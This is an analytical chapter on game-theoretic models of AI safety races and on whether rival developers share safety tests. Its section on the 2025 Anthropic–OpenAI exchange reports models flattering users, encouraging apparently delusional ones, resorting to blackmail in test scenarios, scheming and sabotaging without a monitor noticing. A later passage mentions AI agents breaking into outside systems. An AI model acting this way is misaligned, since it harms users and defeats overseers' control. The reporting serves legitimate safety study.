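*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of fixed length between two developers. A developer that takes safety precautions bears a cost c in every round and needs W rounds to finish. A developer that ignores them avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. In each round the two developers share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and if they finish together they split it. The symbols c and B have new meanings here; earlier, c was the cost of an accident and B was the reward for coming second.

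The table gives a developer's payoff in one round, with the value for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

The game is a Deadlock with these values, and with any positive c and any s above 1. Two unsafe developers split the market just as two safe ones do, and they save the cost of the precautions.

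This table shows how much RAND's condition depends on the interim returns. If C is 1, D is 2 and F is 2.4, mutual acceleration is no longer a punishment while the race lasts. With g and c as before and p at 0.9, the left side of the condition is −8 and the right side is 0.56. A longer race now makes cooperation harder because it adds rounds in which both countries would rather be careless. So a distant finish helps only if interim returns are higher when both countries are careful than when both are careless.

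Han and colleagues penalize carelessness in another way, through a possible setback that wipes out everything an unsafe developer has earned. The probability of a setback is r if the developer ignores safety in every round, and proportionally lower if it ignores safety in only some rounds. Others may also discover the unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing in that round. At a 50% chance of discovery, a safe developer facing an unsafe one averages 1.8 per round instead of 0.6, because it gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught. The calculations below exclude discovery unless otherwise noted.

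Averaged over the rounds that a developer needs to finish, the payoffs for the whole race are:

- two safe developers: B/(2W) + 1 each
- two unsafe developers: (1 − r)[sB/(2W) + 2] each
- an unsafe developer against a safe one: (1 − r)(sB/W + 2.4)
- a safe developer against an unsafe one: 0.6

The factor s appears next to the prize because an unsafe developer collects it after fewer rounds. With a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, both values that Han and colleagues use, the formulas give these results:

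| Risk of a setback (r) | T | R | P | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 51 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 61.0 | 51 | 30.8 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 45.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 0.6 | Stag Hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 15.2 | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Stag Hunt | Safe |

### How strategies spread by imitation

The last column of the table comes from a simulated population, usually of 100 developers. Each follows a fixed strategy rather than working out its best reply, and occasionally compares its payoff with that of another developer chosen at random. It then copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), where x is the other's payoff minus its own and β sets how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At β = 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more about 73% of the time, and someone who earns 10 less about 27% of the time.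 At β = 0, it copies half the time, whatever the payoffs.

Occasionally a developer switches to another strategy at random. The new strategy usually dies out, but sometimes it takes over the whole population. In the very long run, the population spends most of its time with strategies that are easy to switch to and hard to displace. When there are two strategies, the *risk-dominant* one, which earns more on average against an even mix of both, tends to win. At a setback risk of 70%, a safe developer averages 25.8 against such a mix and an unsafe one averages 34.4, so unsafe development spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe.

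If the prize is so large that the round payoffs hardly matter, the thresholds have simple formulas. Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% if s is 1.5. Safe development spreads when r is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% for the same s. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone. With five developers instead of two, its upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who ignores safety and wins.

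Han and colleagues include a third strategy, *conditionally safe*. A developer using it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, as in Tit for Tat. This hardly helps in a short race for a big prize. The developer loses ground to an unsafe rival in the first round, then matches its speed but never catches up, and gets no part of the prize. So conditional safety spreads only above the same 78% threshold as unconditional safety. In RAND's model, retaliation may fail for a different reason, which is that the race is already over.

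The prize matters little when the race is long. Over a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth a hundredth of a point per round. A conditionally safe developer therefore loses almost nothing by being slow in the first round, and its strategy spreads whenever r is above 25%. Developers as a group do better safe than unsafe only when r is above 50%. When r is between 25% and 50%, imitation leads them to be safer than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest that governments might then encourage risk-taking.

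There are two reasons to be wary of that suggestion. "Social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, so it excludes harm to anyone else. The 25% threshold also depends on the odd assumption that a conditionally safe developer that has started copying an unsafe rival gets the unsafe payoff but bears none of the risk. In their supplement, Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hit both players. If an unsafe developer's rival loses everything too, the threshold rises to 50% and the gap closes.

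The conclusion about short races is more robust, because its thresholds stay the same when the risk is shared. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) later told general readers that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. But nobody knows how far away the finish is, so developers can only act on what they believe. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of the model, points out that believing in a race can be enough to create one.

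### An experiment with people in the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

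Each participant played a company and faced one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The round payoffs were those in the table above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. After every round, both players saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

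The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race, while a loser always kept its earnings. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Different groups of participants played with maximums of 10%, 60% and 90%.

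Each round is a Deadlock. Over the whole race, however, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect (1 − r) × 68 each, where r is the maximum risk. The two safe players therefore do better than the two unsafe ones when r is above about 13%. When an always-unsafe player faces an always-safe one, the unsafe player expects (1 − r) × 121.6 points and the safe player gets 5.4.

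| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt | 56% |

If players make the same choice in every round, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%. None of the three groups faced a risk in that range.

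Players who can react to each other can do better than by sticking to one choice. Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the race lasts nine rounds, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who picks Unsafe only in the first round stays half a step ahead, wins with a setback risk of under 7%, and expects about 103 points instead of 59. Always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

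If the rival instead starts Safe and then copies, a first player who opens with Unsafe and then copies will alternate unsafe rounds with the rival and win after making five Unsafe choices in nine rounds. At a maximum risk of 60%, the first player expects about 76 points, which is more than the 59 from mutual safety. At 90%, it expects about 57, which is slightly less. Averaging over races of different lengths, Fernández Domingos and Han find that starting Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at 90% among the four strategies they compare. Part of the reason is that losers face no risk. Against a player who is always unsafe, one who copies but stays half a step behind gets 16.6 points in nine rounds, while one who is also unsafe from the start expects 6.8.

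### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han *preregistered* the study, meaning that they publicly recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. This stops researchers from claiming that they predicted whatever pattern they find. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often participants chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

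The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. This group did choose Unsafe more often, though the difference only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups also took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

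After finding nothing in the planned comparisons, the researchers looked for other patterns. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

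The finding about the rival's last move is the strongest of these, but its size depends on the method. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of significance, possibly because that analysis gives each group of players its own baseline. If some pairs were more reckless than others, an Unsafe choice in those pairs would often follow the rival's Unsafe choice even if neither player was reacting to the other.

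The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, which did not separate cases by the players' previous choices, players who were *ahead* were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this wasn't significant either. Together, these analyses explain very little of the variation in people's choices.

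Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model of imitation to the data, in which players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy their rival after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. The model reproduces the overall pattern, with more Unsafe choices in the 10% group and little difference between the other two. To get this fit, they had to make imitation very noisy. At the best-fitting β of 0.01, a player has only a 62% chance of copying another player who earned 50 points more. When they made imitation depend much more on payoffs, the model predicted almost no Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90%, where participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

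### From participants to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several limits of their study. The race was short and simple, while real ones involve many competitors, uncertain capabilities, regulators and reputations. The strategies in their model are cruder than what people did. Only the player who took a risk could suffer from it, although many real safety failures harm others. The main findings came from exploratory analyses. Because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race, the links between one round and the next don't establish cause and effect.

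They also acknowledge that every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules, and that only the maximum risk differed. This matters for their advice that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, because testing whether competition makes people less careful would require comparing people who face a rival with people who don't, or a large prize with a small one. In this experiment everyone competed for a £2 prize, which was far larger than the other payoffs, such as the two pence for a Safe choice in a round with a Safe rival.

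Experiments like this one can test assumptions about behaviour. Many models assume that players find their best reply, but at the highest risk these participants were far from doing so, even though they had passed a test on the rules. The experiment is also some evidence against the idea that only people who like taking risks will develop technology unsafely. If a larger, preregistered study confirmed the response to the rival's last move, modellers would have better reason to assume that some players retaliate.

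But the researchers chose the payoffs, so we can't infer from the participants' choices what a company gains by cutting its tests short, or whether it would be in a Deadlock, a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. The participants were anonymous, had two minutes for each decision and could lose only a few pounds that they had just won. A company has lawyers, investors and staff who may disagree with each other, and it can spend months on a decision that puts its survival at risk. These differences could make companies more careful than the participants or less so.

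Participants also knew exactly how much risk their rival had taken, because the screen showed it after every round. A company can see when a rival releases a new system, but it usually can't see which tests the rival ran first or what the results were unless the rival discloses them.

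## Sharing safety tests as a game

Telling rivals about safety tests is a separate decision from running them. A developer can test its system thoroughly and keep everything it learns to itself, or run a few quick tests and publish them all. The payoffs can be ordered differently for the two decisions, so two companies could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma over finishing their tests and in a Stag Hunt over sharing them. The payoffs from sharing also depend on what a company would share.

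### Four things a developer can share

Test methods are the questions, tools and scoring rules that a developer uses to look for dangerous behaviour. Sharing them takes staff time and gives up any advantage the developer had from better tests, but it saves a rival the work of inventing its own tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects such exchanges to avoid redundant work and raise minimum safety standards across the industry.

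A developer that publishes a bad safety test result for its system can lose customers, and even a neutral result can show rivals what the system can do. But a rival whose system has the same weakness can use the result to fix it before anyone gets hurt. Some results are too sensitive to share freely, such as those on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that rival countries would find it harder to cooperate on testing than on written procedures.

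A developer can also give a rival access to its model so that the rival can run its own tests. This exposes the model to people who would profit from its failures and might learn how it works. The rival learns how well its tests work on an unfamiliar system. But the developer also benefits directly, because outsiders may notice problems that its own staff missed.

Incident reports cover accidents and near misses. A company that shares one can face lawsuits, investigations and bad press, while its rivals learn from the mistake without having made it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. Failures that a company keeps private therefore don't appear in them.

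In the United States, competition law can further discourage sharing. It prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead lists exchanging commercially sensitive information as a possible problem. He thinks even the possibility of legal action could deter companies from useful cooperation. He also examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar work when they learn of the failure. A developer that reported a failure would fall less far behind, because its rivals would have to pause too. But if the companies signed a contract to do this, a court might well treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

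### Different findings

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B have each tested a new system and found a flaw. Each can cooperate by sharing its finding or defect by withholding it. A useful finding adds v to the payoff of the developer that can act on it, and sharing a finding reduces the sharer's payoff by k.

Suppose first that A and B have found different flaws, and that both systems have both flaws. Each developer can already fix the flaw it found. If B shares its finding, A can fix the other flaw as well and gains v. If A shares, it pays k but also gains e, because an accident at B would have hurt A too, perhaps by frightening customers away from the whole industry. The payoffs are:

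- T = v
- R = v + e − k
- P = 0
- S = e − k

With v = 3, k = 2 and e = 1, the values of T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 0 and −1, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sharing changes A's payoff by e − k, or −1, whatever B does. If e is 2.5, the payoffs become 3, 3.5, 0 and 0.5. The game is then Harmony, and each developer shares even if the other never does. But e could be negative if an accident at B would mainly send B's customers to A.

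Each shared finding brings the two developers v + e in total, of which the sharer gets only e. If k is between e and v + e, sharing is worthwhile for the pair but not for the sharer, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If k is above v + e, the game is Deadlock, and both developers are better off if neither shares.

A similar gap can discourage companies from looking for flaws at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. One proposed remedy is to make AI companies buy insurance from a mutual insurer that they own together, so that they in effect pay for joint safety research.

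### Duplicate findings

Now suppose that A and B have found the same flaw, in software that both use but neither controls. The people who maintain the software can fix it once somebody gives them a test that reproduces the flaw. One test serves both developers, and if both offer to share, they split the cost of preparing it. The payoffs become:

- T = v
- R = v − k/2
- S = v − k
- P = 0

With v = 3 and k = 2, T, R, S and P are 3, 2, 1 and 0. This is Hawk-Dove, so each developer would like the other to report the flaw but would report it alone if necessary. Each payoff is one less than in the Hawk-Dove row of the table of five games, so the mixed equilibrium is the same. In that equilibrium, each developer reports the flaw half the time, so a quarter of the time neither does, even though either would rather have reported it alone than left it unreported.

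If k rises to 4, the payoffs become T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. A developer that reports the flaw alone now loses more by reporting it than it gains from the fix, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Game theorists call the version with the lower cost the *snowdrift game*. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. If either clears the road, both can get home. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night in the car.

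In a related game, the *volunteer's dilemma*, one volunteer is enough, but everyone who volunteers bears the full burden. This would fit developers who each prepare a report without knowing that others are doing the same. With v = 3 and k = 2, a developer is indifferent between reporting and waiting when the chance that nobody else will report is two-thirds. With two developers, each reports a third of the time, and the flaw goes unreported 44% of the time. With five, each reports about 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 60%.

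The developers could prevent this by agreeing on a convention, such as that whoever finds a flaw first reports it. Animals can settle a contest in a similar way, by letting the owner of a territory keep it. In the two-developer game, neither developer would gain by breaking the rule alone. The one that should report would lose the fix if it stayed silent, and the other, by reporting, would take on part or all of the burden of a report it could have left to the first.

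### Findings that work only together

In the last version of the story, A knows which inputs trigger the flaw and B knows which part of the software fails. The maintainers need both facts. If only one developer reports, it loses k and nobody benefits. So R = v − k, S = −k, and both T and P are 0.

With v = 3 and k = 1, R is 2 and S is −1, and the game is a Stag Hunt. If B shares with probability q, A expects 3q − 1 from sharing and 0 from withholding. Sharing is therefore better if A thinks B will share with probability above one third, or above k/v in general.

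T is 0 here only because the findings go to the maintainers. If B sent its half directly to A, A might be able to combine the halves and protect its own system without telling anyone. T would then be 3, and the Stag Hunt would become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A go-between could also help in the Prisoner's Dilemma where the developers have different findings, by releasing the reports only once both have arrived. A developer that withheld its report would then get 0 instead of 3, while two that submitted reports would get 2 each. This works only if preparing an unreleased report takes few resources and the go-between can reject trivial findings. If it couldn't reject them, A could submit something worthless to get B's report.

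### When a rival starts to share

Suppose B starts sharing for a reason unrelated to A, such as a new law in B's country. The table shows how much sharing changes A's payoff before and after B starts sharing.

| Findings | A's gain from sharing if B withholds | A's gain from sharing if B shares | A's response when B starts sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different, e = 1 | −1 | −1 | None; it still withholds |
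| Different, e = 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None; it still shares |
| Duplicate, k = 2 | 1 | −1 | It stops sharing |
| Duplicate, k = 4 | −1 | −2 | None; it still withholds |
| Useful only together | −1 | 2 | It starts sharing |

These responses could help an observer tell the games apart without measuring any payoffs, but only if the cause of B's change doesn't also affect the other company. If a scandal makes both companies start publishing incident reports in the same month, one may seem to have followed the other, as in a Stag Hunt. But the scandal may have raised e for both, so that each would have started sharing regardless of what the other did.

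The same two companies can also play different games over different findings. A common set of test questions is most useful for comparing systems if both companies use it, which resembles the Stag Hunt. A flaw in shared software is closer to the snowdrift game, and one company may not know about an accident inside the other. If B starts sharing all three, A might adopt the common questions, stop reporting flaws in the shared software and still not disclose its own accidents. Someone who only counted A's publications could miss these different responses.

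### Why reciprocity can look like a Stag Hunt

Two companies that make new findings every year can each share on condition that the other does too. Suppose they play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. Each company either never shares or reciprocates by playing Tit for Tat.

Two reciprocators each get 2 per round, or 20 over an expected ten rounds. A company that never shares gets 3 from a reciprocator in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the reciprocator gets −1. Two companies that never share each get 0.

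| | Other reciprocates | Other never shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocates** | 20 | −1 |
| **Never shares** | 3 | 0 |

Each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice between these two strategies is a Stag Hunt whenever the chance of another round is above one third. An outsider would see the same behaviour in either case. Two companies might share year after year because each expects the other to continue, or neither might share because each expects nothing in return. If one stopped sharing, the other would soon stop too.

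The two games would lead to different behavior when retaliation was impossible. Suppose both companies know that B is about to leave the business, and A expects B to share one last time. If their findings work only together, A should still share, because it gets 2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, A should withhold its last finding, because it gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. The same difference would appear with any finding that A could hide without B ever learning of it, but outsiders are unlikely to learn of such cases either.

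### Promises to share

In a Stag Hunt, a company may want to convince its rival that it will share. If the findings are useful only when combined, a company that withholds its own gets 0 whatever its rival does. It gains nothing from a false promise, so its rival has some reason to believe a promise to share. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that never intends to share can gain 3 by persuading a reciprocator to share first.

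Rosenstock studies such promises as *signals*, meaning observable actions by a company from which others can draw conclusions. A signal can remain informative despite the temptation to deceive if it is hard to fake or if sending it requires a sacrifice. For instance, a gazelle that jumps high in front of a predator signals that it would be hard to catch, and a weak gazelle can't easily jump as high.

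Suppose a company must build an expensive reporting system before its rival will trust it. With the numbers above, a company that means to reciprocate gains 20 by winning that trust, while one that means to cheat gains 3. A system that costs between 3 and 20 is therefore worth building only for the company that means to reciprocate.

Companies may also need a way to recover from a missed report. In a model by Rosenstock and O'Connor, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can apologise after defecting. Cooperation can spread even if some apologies are insincere, provided that apologies reduce the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, and that the players meet often enough. Some players must also be willing to accept apologies from the start, at the risk of being exploited.

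Sharing test results may be the easiest of the four kinds of sharing to use misleadingly. Rosenstock notes that companies often publicise a good score and leave out poor scores on related measures, and that people generally regard this as normal business. Giving a rival access to a model is harder to fake because the rival chooses the tests, but a company could supply a safer version than the one it sells. Rewarding companies for the number of incidents they report might produce many trivial reports. Rosenstock gives the example of a British colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

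### Sharing that speeds up the rival

In the game so far, a shared finding has only made the rival safer, but in practice it can also make the rival's system more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a safety technique that also improves performance. Bucknall and colleagues therefore distinguish the worry that cooperation between countries will advance dangerous capabilities everywhere from the worry that it will help the rival more than the country that shares.

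A leader might accept some of this risk in return for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal can hold without outside enforcement, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Paying the laggard to stay out may not work, because once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard's threat to race is no longer credible and the leader has no reason to keep paying. When the rewards for leading are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

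Helping a laggard catch up can make a race more or less dangerous, depending partly on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it could add to the danger. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close behind may cut corners to get ahead, in which case the shared risk falls if it catches up.

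Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what would happen if every company published all its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead by doing more research, and each company's research would make everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own. All the companies would then slow to the pace that suits them best as a group. With Gan's illustrative numbers, this would lengthen a dangerous period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69. Gan acknowledges that actual companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. The result is also about capability findings, so it doesn't establish that publishing safety tests alone would slow anyone down.

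### Sharing that lets the rival take more risk

People sometimes use a technology less carefully when it is made safer, which economists call *risk compensation*. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that this can reduce or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if the rivals were not already using them.

In a constructed example, B can release a limited system worth 4 to it, with a 1% chance of an accident, or a full system worth 10, with a 20% chance. An accident would cost A and B 40 each. B expects 3.6 from the limited system and 2 from the full one, so it releases the limited one. Then A shares a finding that halves the risk of the full system. B now expects 6 from the full system and releases it, which raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 10%. Sharing the finding makes B better off by 2.4 but increases A's expected loss by 3.6.

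A finding that cut the risk of the full system below 1% would have made both developers safer. A smaller improvement would also have helped if B had already been releasing the full system. Findings are dangerous when they lower the risk enough for B to start releasing the full system, but not enough to offset the risk added by that decision.

If A and B each have such a finding for the other, v is 2.4 and e is −3.6. Even if sharing costs nothing, T is 2.4, R is −1.2, P is 0 and S is −3.6. The game is Deadlock, and both developers would rather neither shared than both did.

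Relying on each other's safety work can have a similar effect. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe a race model in which both the winner's and the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Suppose a set of tests costs a developer 2 and reduces its expected loss by 3 if only its own tests matter. If both developers' tests count equally, each set reduces each developer's expected loss by 1.5, so neither gains by running its own tests, although both would gain if both did. In the full model, less capable developers take more care because their precautions matter even if they lose, but the incentive to do less is stronger and the overall risk rises.

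For races where the loser can also cause a disaster, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving the more capable developers reasons to take precautions, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They call their conclusions tentative and warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

Rosenstock objects to the way work by Stafford and Trager treats shared knowledge as a single amount, because a rival learns different things from different pieces of evidence. In the constructed example, if A told B how to halve the risk of the full system, B would release that system. But if B wrongly thought the full system had a 10% chance of causing an accident, and A showed it test results that put the chance at 20%, B would release the limited system instead.

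## What developers have shared, and how well the games describe it

The sharing games differ in how a developer responds when a rival starts or stops sharing. To check them against real companies, we need to know what each company did, when, and what it knew about its rivals at the time. The public record seldom covers all of this. We also have to separate what companies promised from what they did, since a promise may be insincere.

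### The exchange of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's AI models for dangerous behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

Each company tested only models that the other already sold, using the other's public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because they would have blocked many of the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not products such as ChatGPT, which have further protections. OpenAI could read and quote the Claude models' written reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that need the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

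| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Main subjects** | Flattery, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, inventing facts, scheming |
| **Better results** | o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests | Claude did very well at keeping to its original instructions |
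| **Worse results** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude's safeguards were easier to bypass than those of o3 and o4-mini |

Anthropic used a version of Claude to play users in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude Opus 4 scored the replies. Every model except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, agreeing too readily with users. At worst, models encouraged users who seemed to be delusional. In a separate set of invented scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The Claude models were better than OpenAI's at carrying out sabotage without a monitor noticing, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their test setup, which handicapped OpenAI's models.

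OpenAI found that both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few false statements, while o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, and o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

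Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused tools in about 6% of the transcripts. OpenAI designed almost all of its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models scheming.

### Which game the exchange fits

In the sharing games, a company reveals a flaw it found in its own system, and its rival benefits. In this exchange, each company instead published flaws in its rival's system. The cooperative choice was to relax the filters and let the rival look for flaws.

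Suppose that a developer whose model is tested gains findings worth v but loses k through bad publicity, and that a developer who tests a rival's model gains practice worth t. Bowman and colleagues mention both benefits, saying that Anthropic learned about its own models' limitations from OpenAI's results and improved its tools by testing OpenAI's models. If opening a model to a rival's tests counts as cooperating, then T = t, R = v − k + t, P = 0 and S = v − k. In a constructed example, v is 3 and t is 1.

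| Cost of bad publicity (k) | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 0, 1 | Harmony |
| 3.5 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 1, −1, 0, −2 | Deadlock |

Several features of the exchange probably kept k low. Customers could already have found many of the same flaws. The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to prevent major misunderstandings. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by then, so in its post it could point to improvements on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had found, and Anthropic made a similar point about Claude Opus 4.1. This fits Harmony, in which each company would have opened its models even if the other had refused.

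But the companies opened their models to each other in the same weeks and published on the same day, and two wary players in a Stag Hunt or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would also want that timing. We could tell these games apart if we knew whether either company would have relaxed its filters for a rival that kept its own in place. Neither has said publicly that it would. Refusing wouldn't have prevented testing altogether, since Anthropic had already published results on OpenAI's models in its study of blackmail and similar behaviour. So the exchange is evidence about a rather small concession.

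### A second round that may not have happened

Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They found that coordinating with a rival takes a lot of organisation and that testers often lack experience with the other company's models. OpenAI, though, described the tests as straightforward to run overall. Bowman and colleagues saw more promise in releasing test materials for anyone to use. Anthropic has done this with several sets of tests, and it also lists Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. A company that gives its methods to everyone, including rivals that give nothing back, is acting as it would in Harmony, but it may not be as generous with its unpublished findings.

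On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported something closer to a second round. According to a South Korean account of that report, SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the two companies and their lawyers had worked earlier that year on a legally binding agreement to look for hidden risks in each other's models. Both companies declined to comment. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal would have excluded unreleased models and that neither side would have kept the other's data.

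Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* says the talks were still under way. SBS reports that it was unclear whether the companies had finished the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems that summer. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons, but relies on a second-hand summary. Neither company seems to have published results from a second exchange by late November 2026.

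If the companies did drop the deal, almost any of the games could explain it. They might have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma and failed to agree on penalties, or in a Stag Hunt and lost confidence in each other after the break-ins. Or they might have been in a Deadlock and found that the deal was worse for both than no deal. Drafts of the contract would help separate these explanations, because arguments over penalties would suggest a Prisoner's Dilemma and arguments over who should go first would suggest a Stag Hunt. The one detail we have, the ban on keeping data, suggests that the companies saw a way to exploit the arrangement. Ehsan points out that a tester could use the answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper imitation of it.

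Ehsan also suggests that liability makes such deals unstable. Elon Musk, who had proposed that rivals check each other's models before release, said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it ignored a rival's warning. That liability would give companies a reason not to want findings about their own models. The sharing games exclude this possibility by making v positive.

Suppose fixing a flaw would save a company 3 in expected accident losses but cost it 5 in delay. If nobody tells the company about the flaw, it releases the model. After a written warning, releasing the model unchanged adds 4 in expected liability, so the company fixes the flaw and ends up 2 worse off than if it had never known. With v at −2, k at 2 and t at 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 1, −3, 0 and −4, so the game is Deadlock. The public could still be much safer if the companies tested each other, because each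 company counts only its own share of the accident losses.

### Sharing out of public view

Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026). Some of what they learn may reach rivals without reaching the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models.

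Developers may also have other channels for sharing. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said this at a briefing in Washington.

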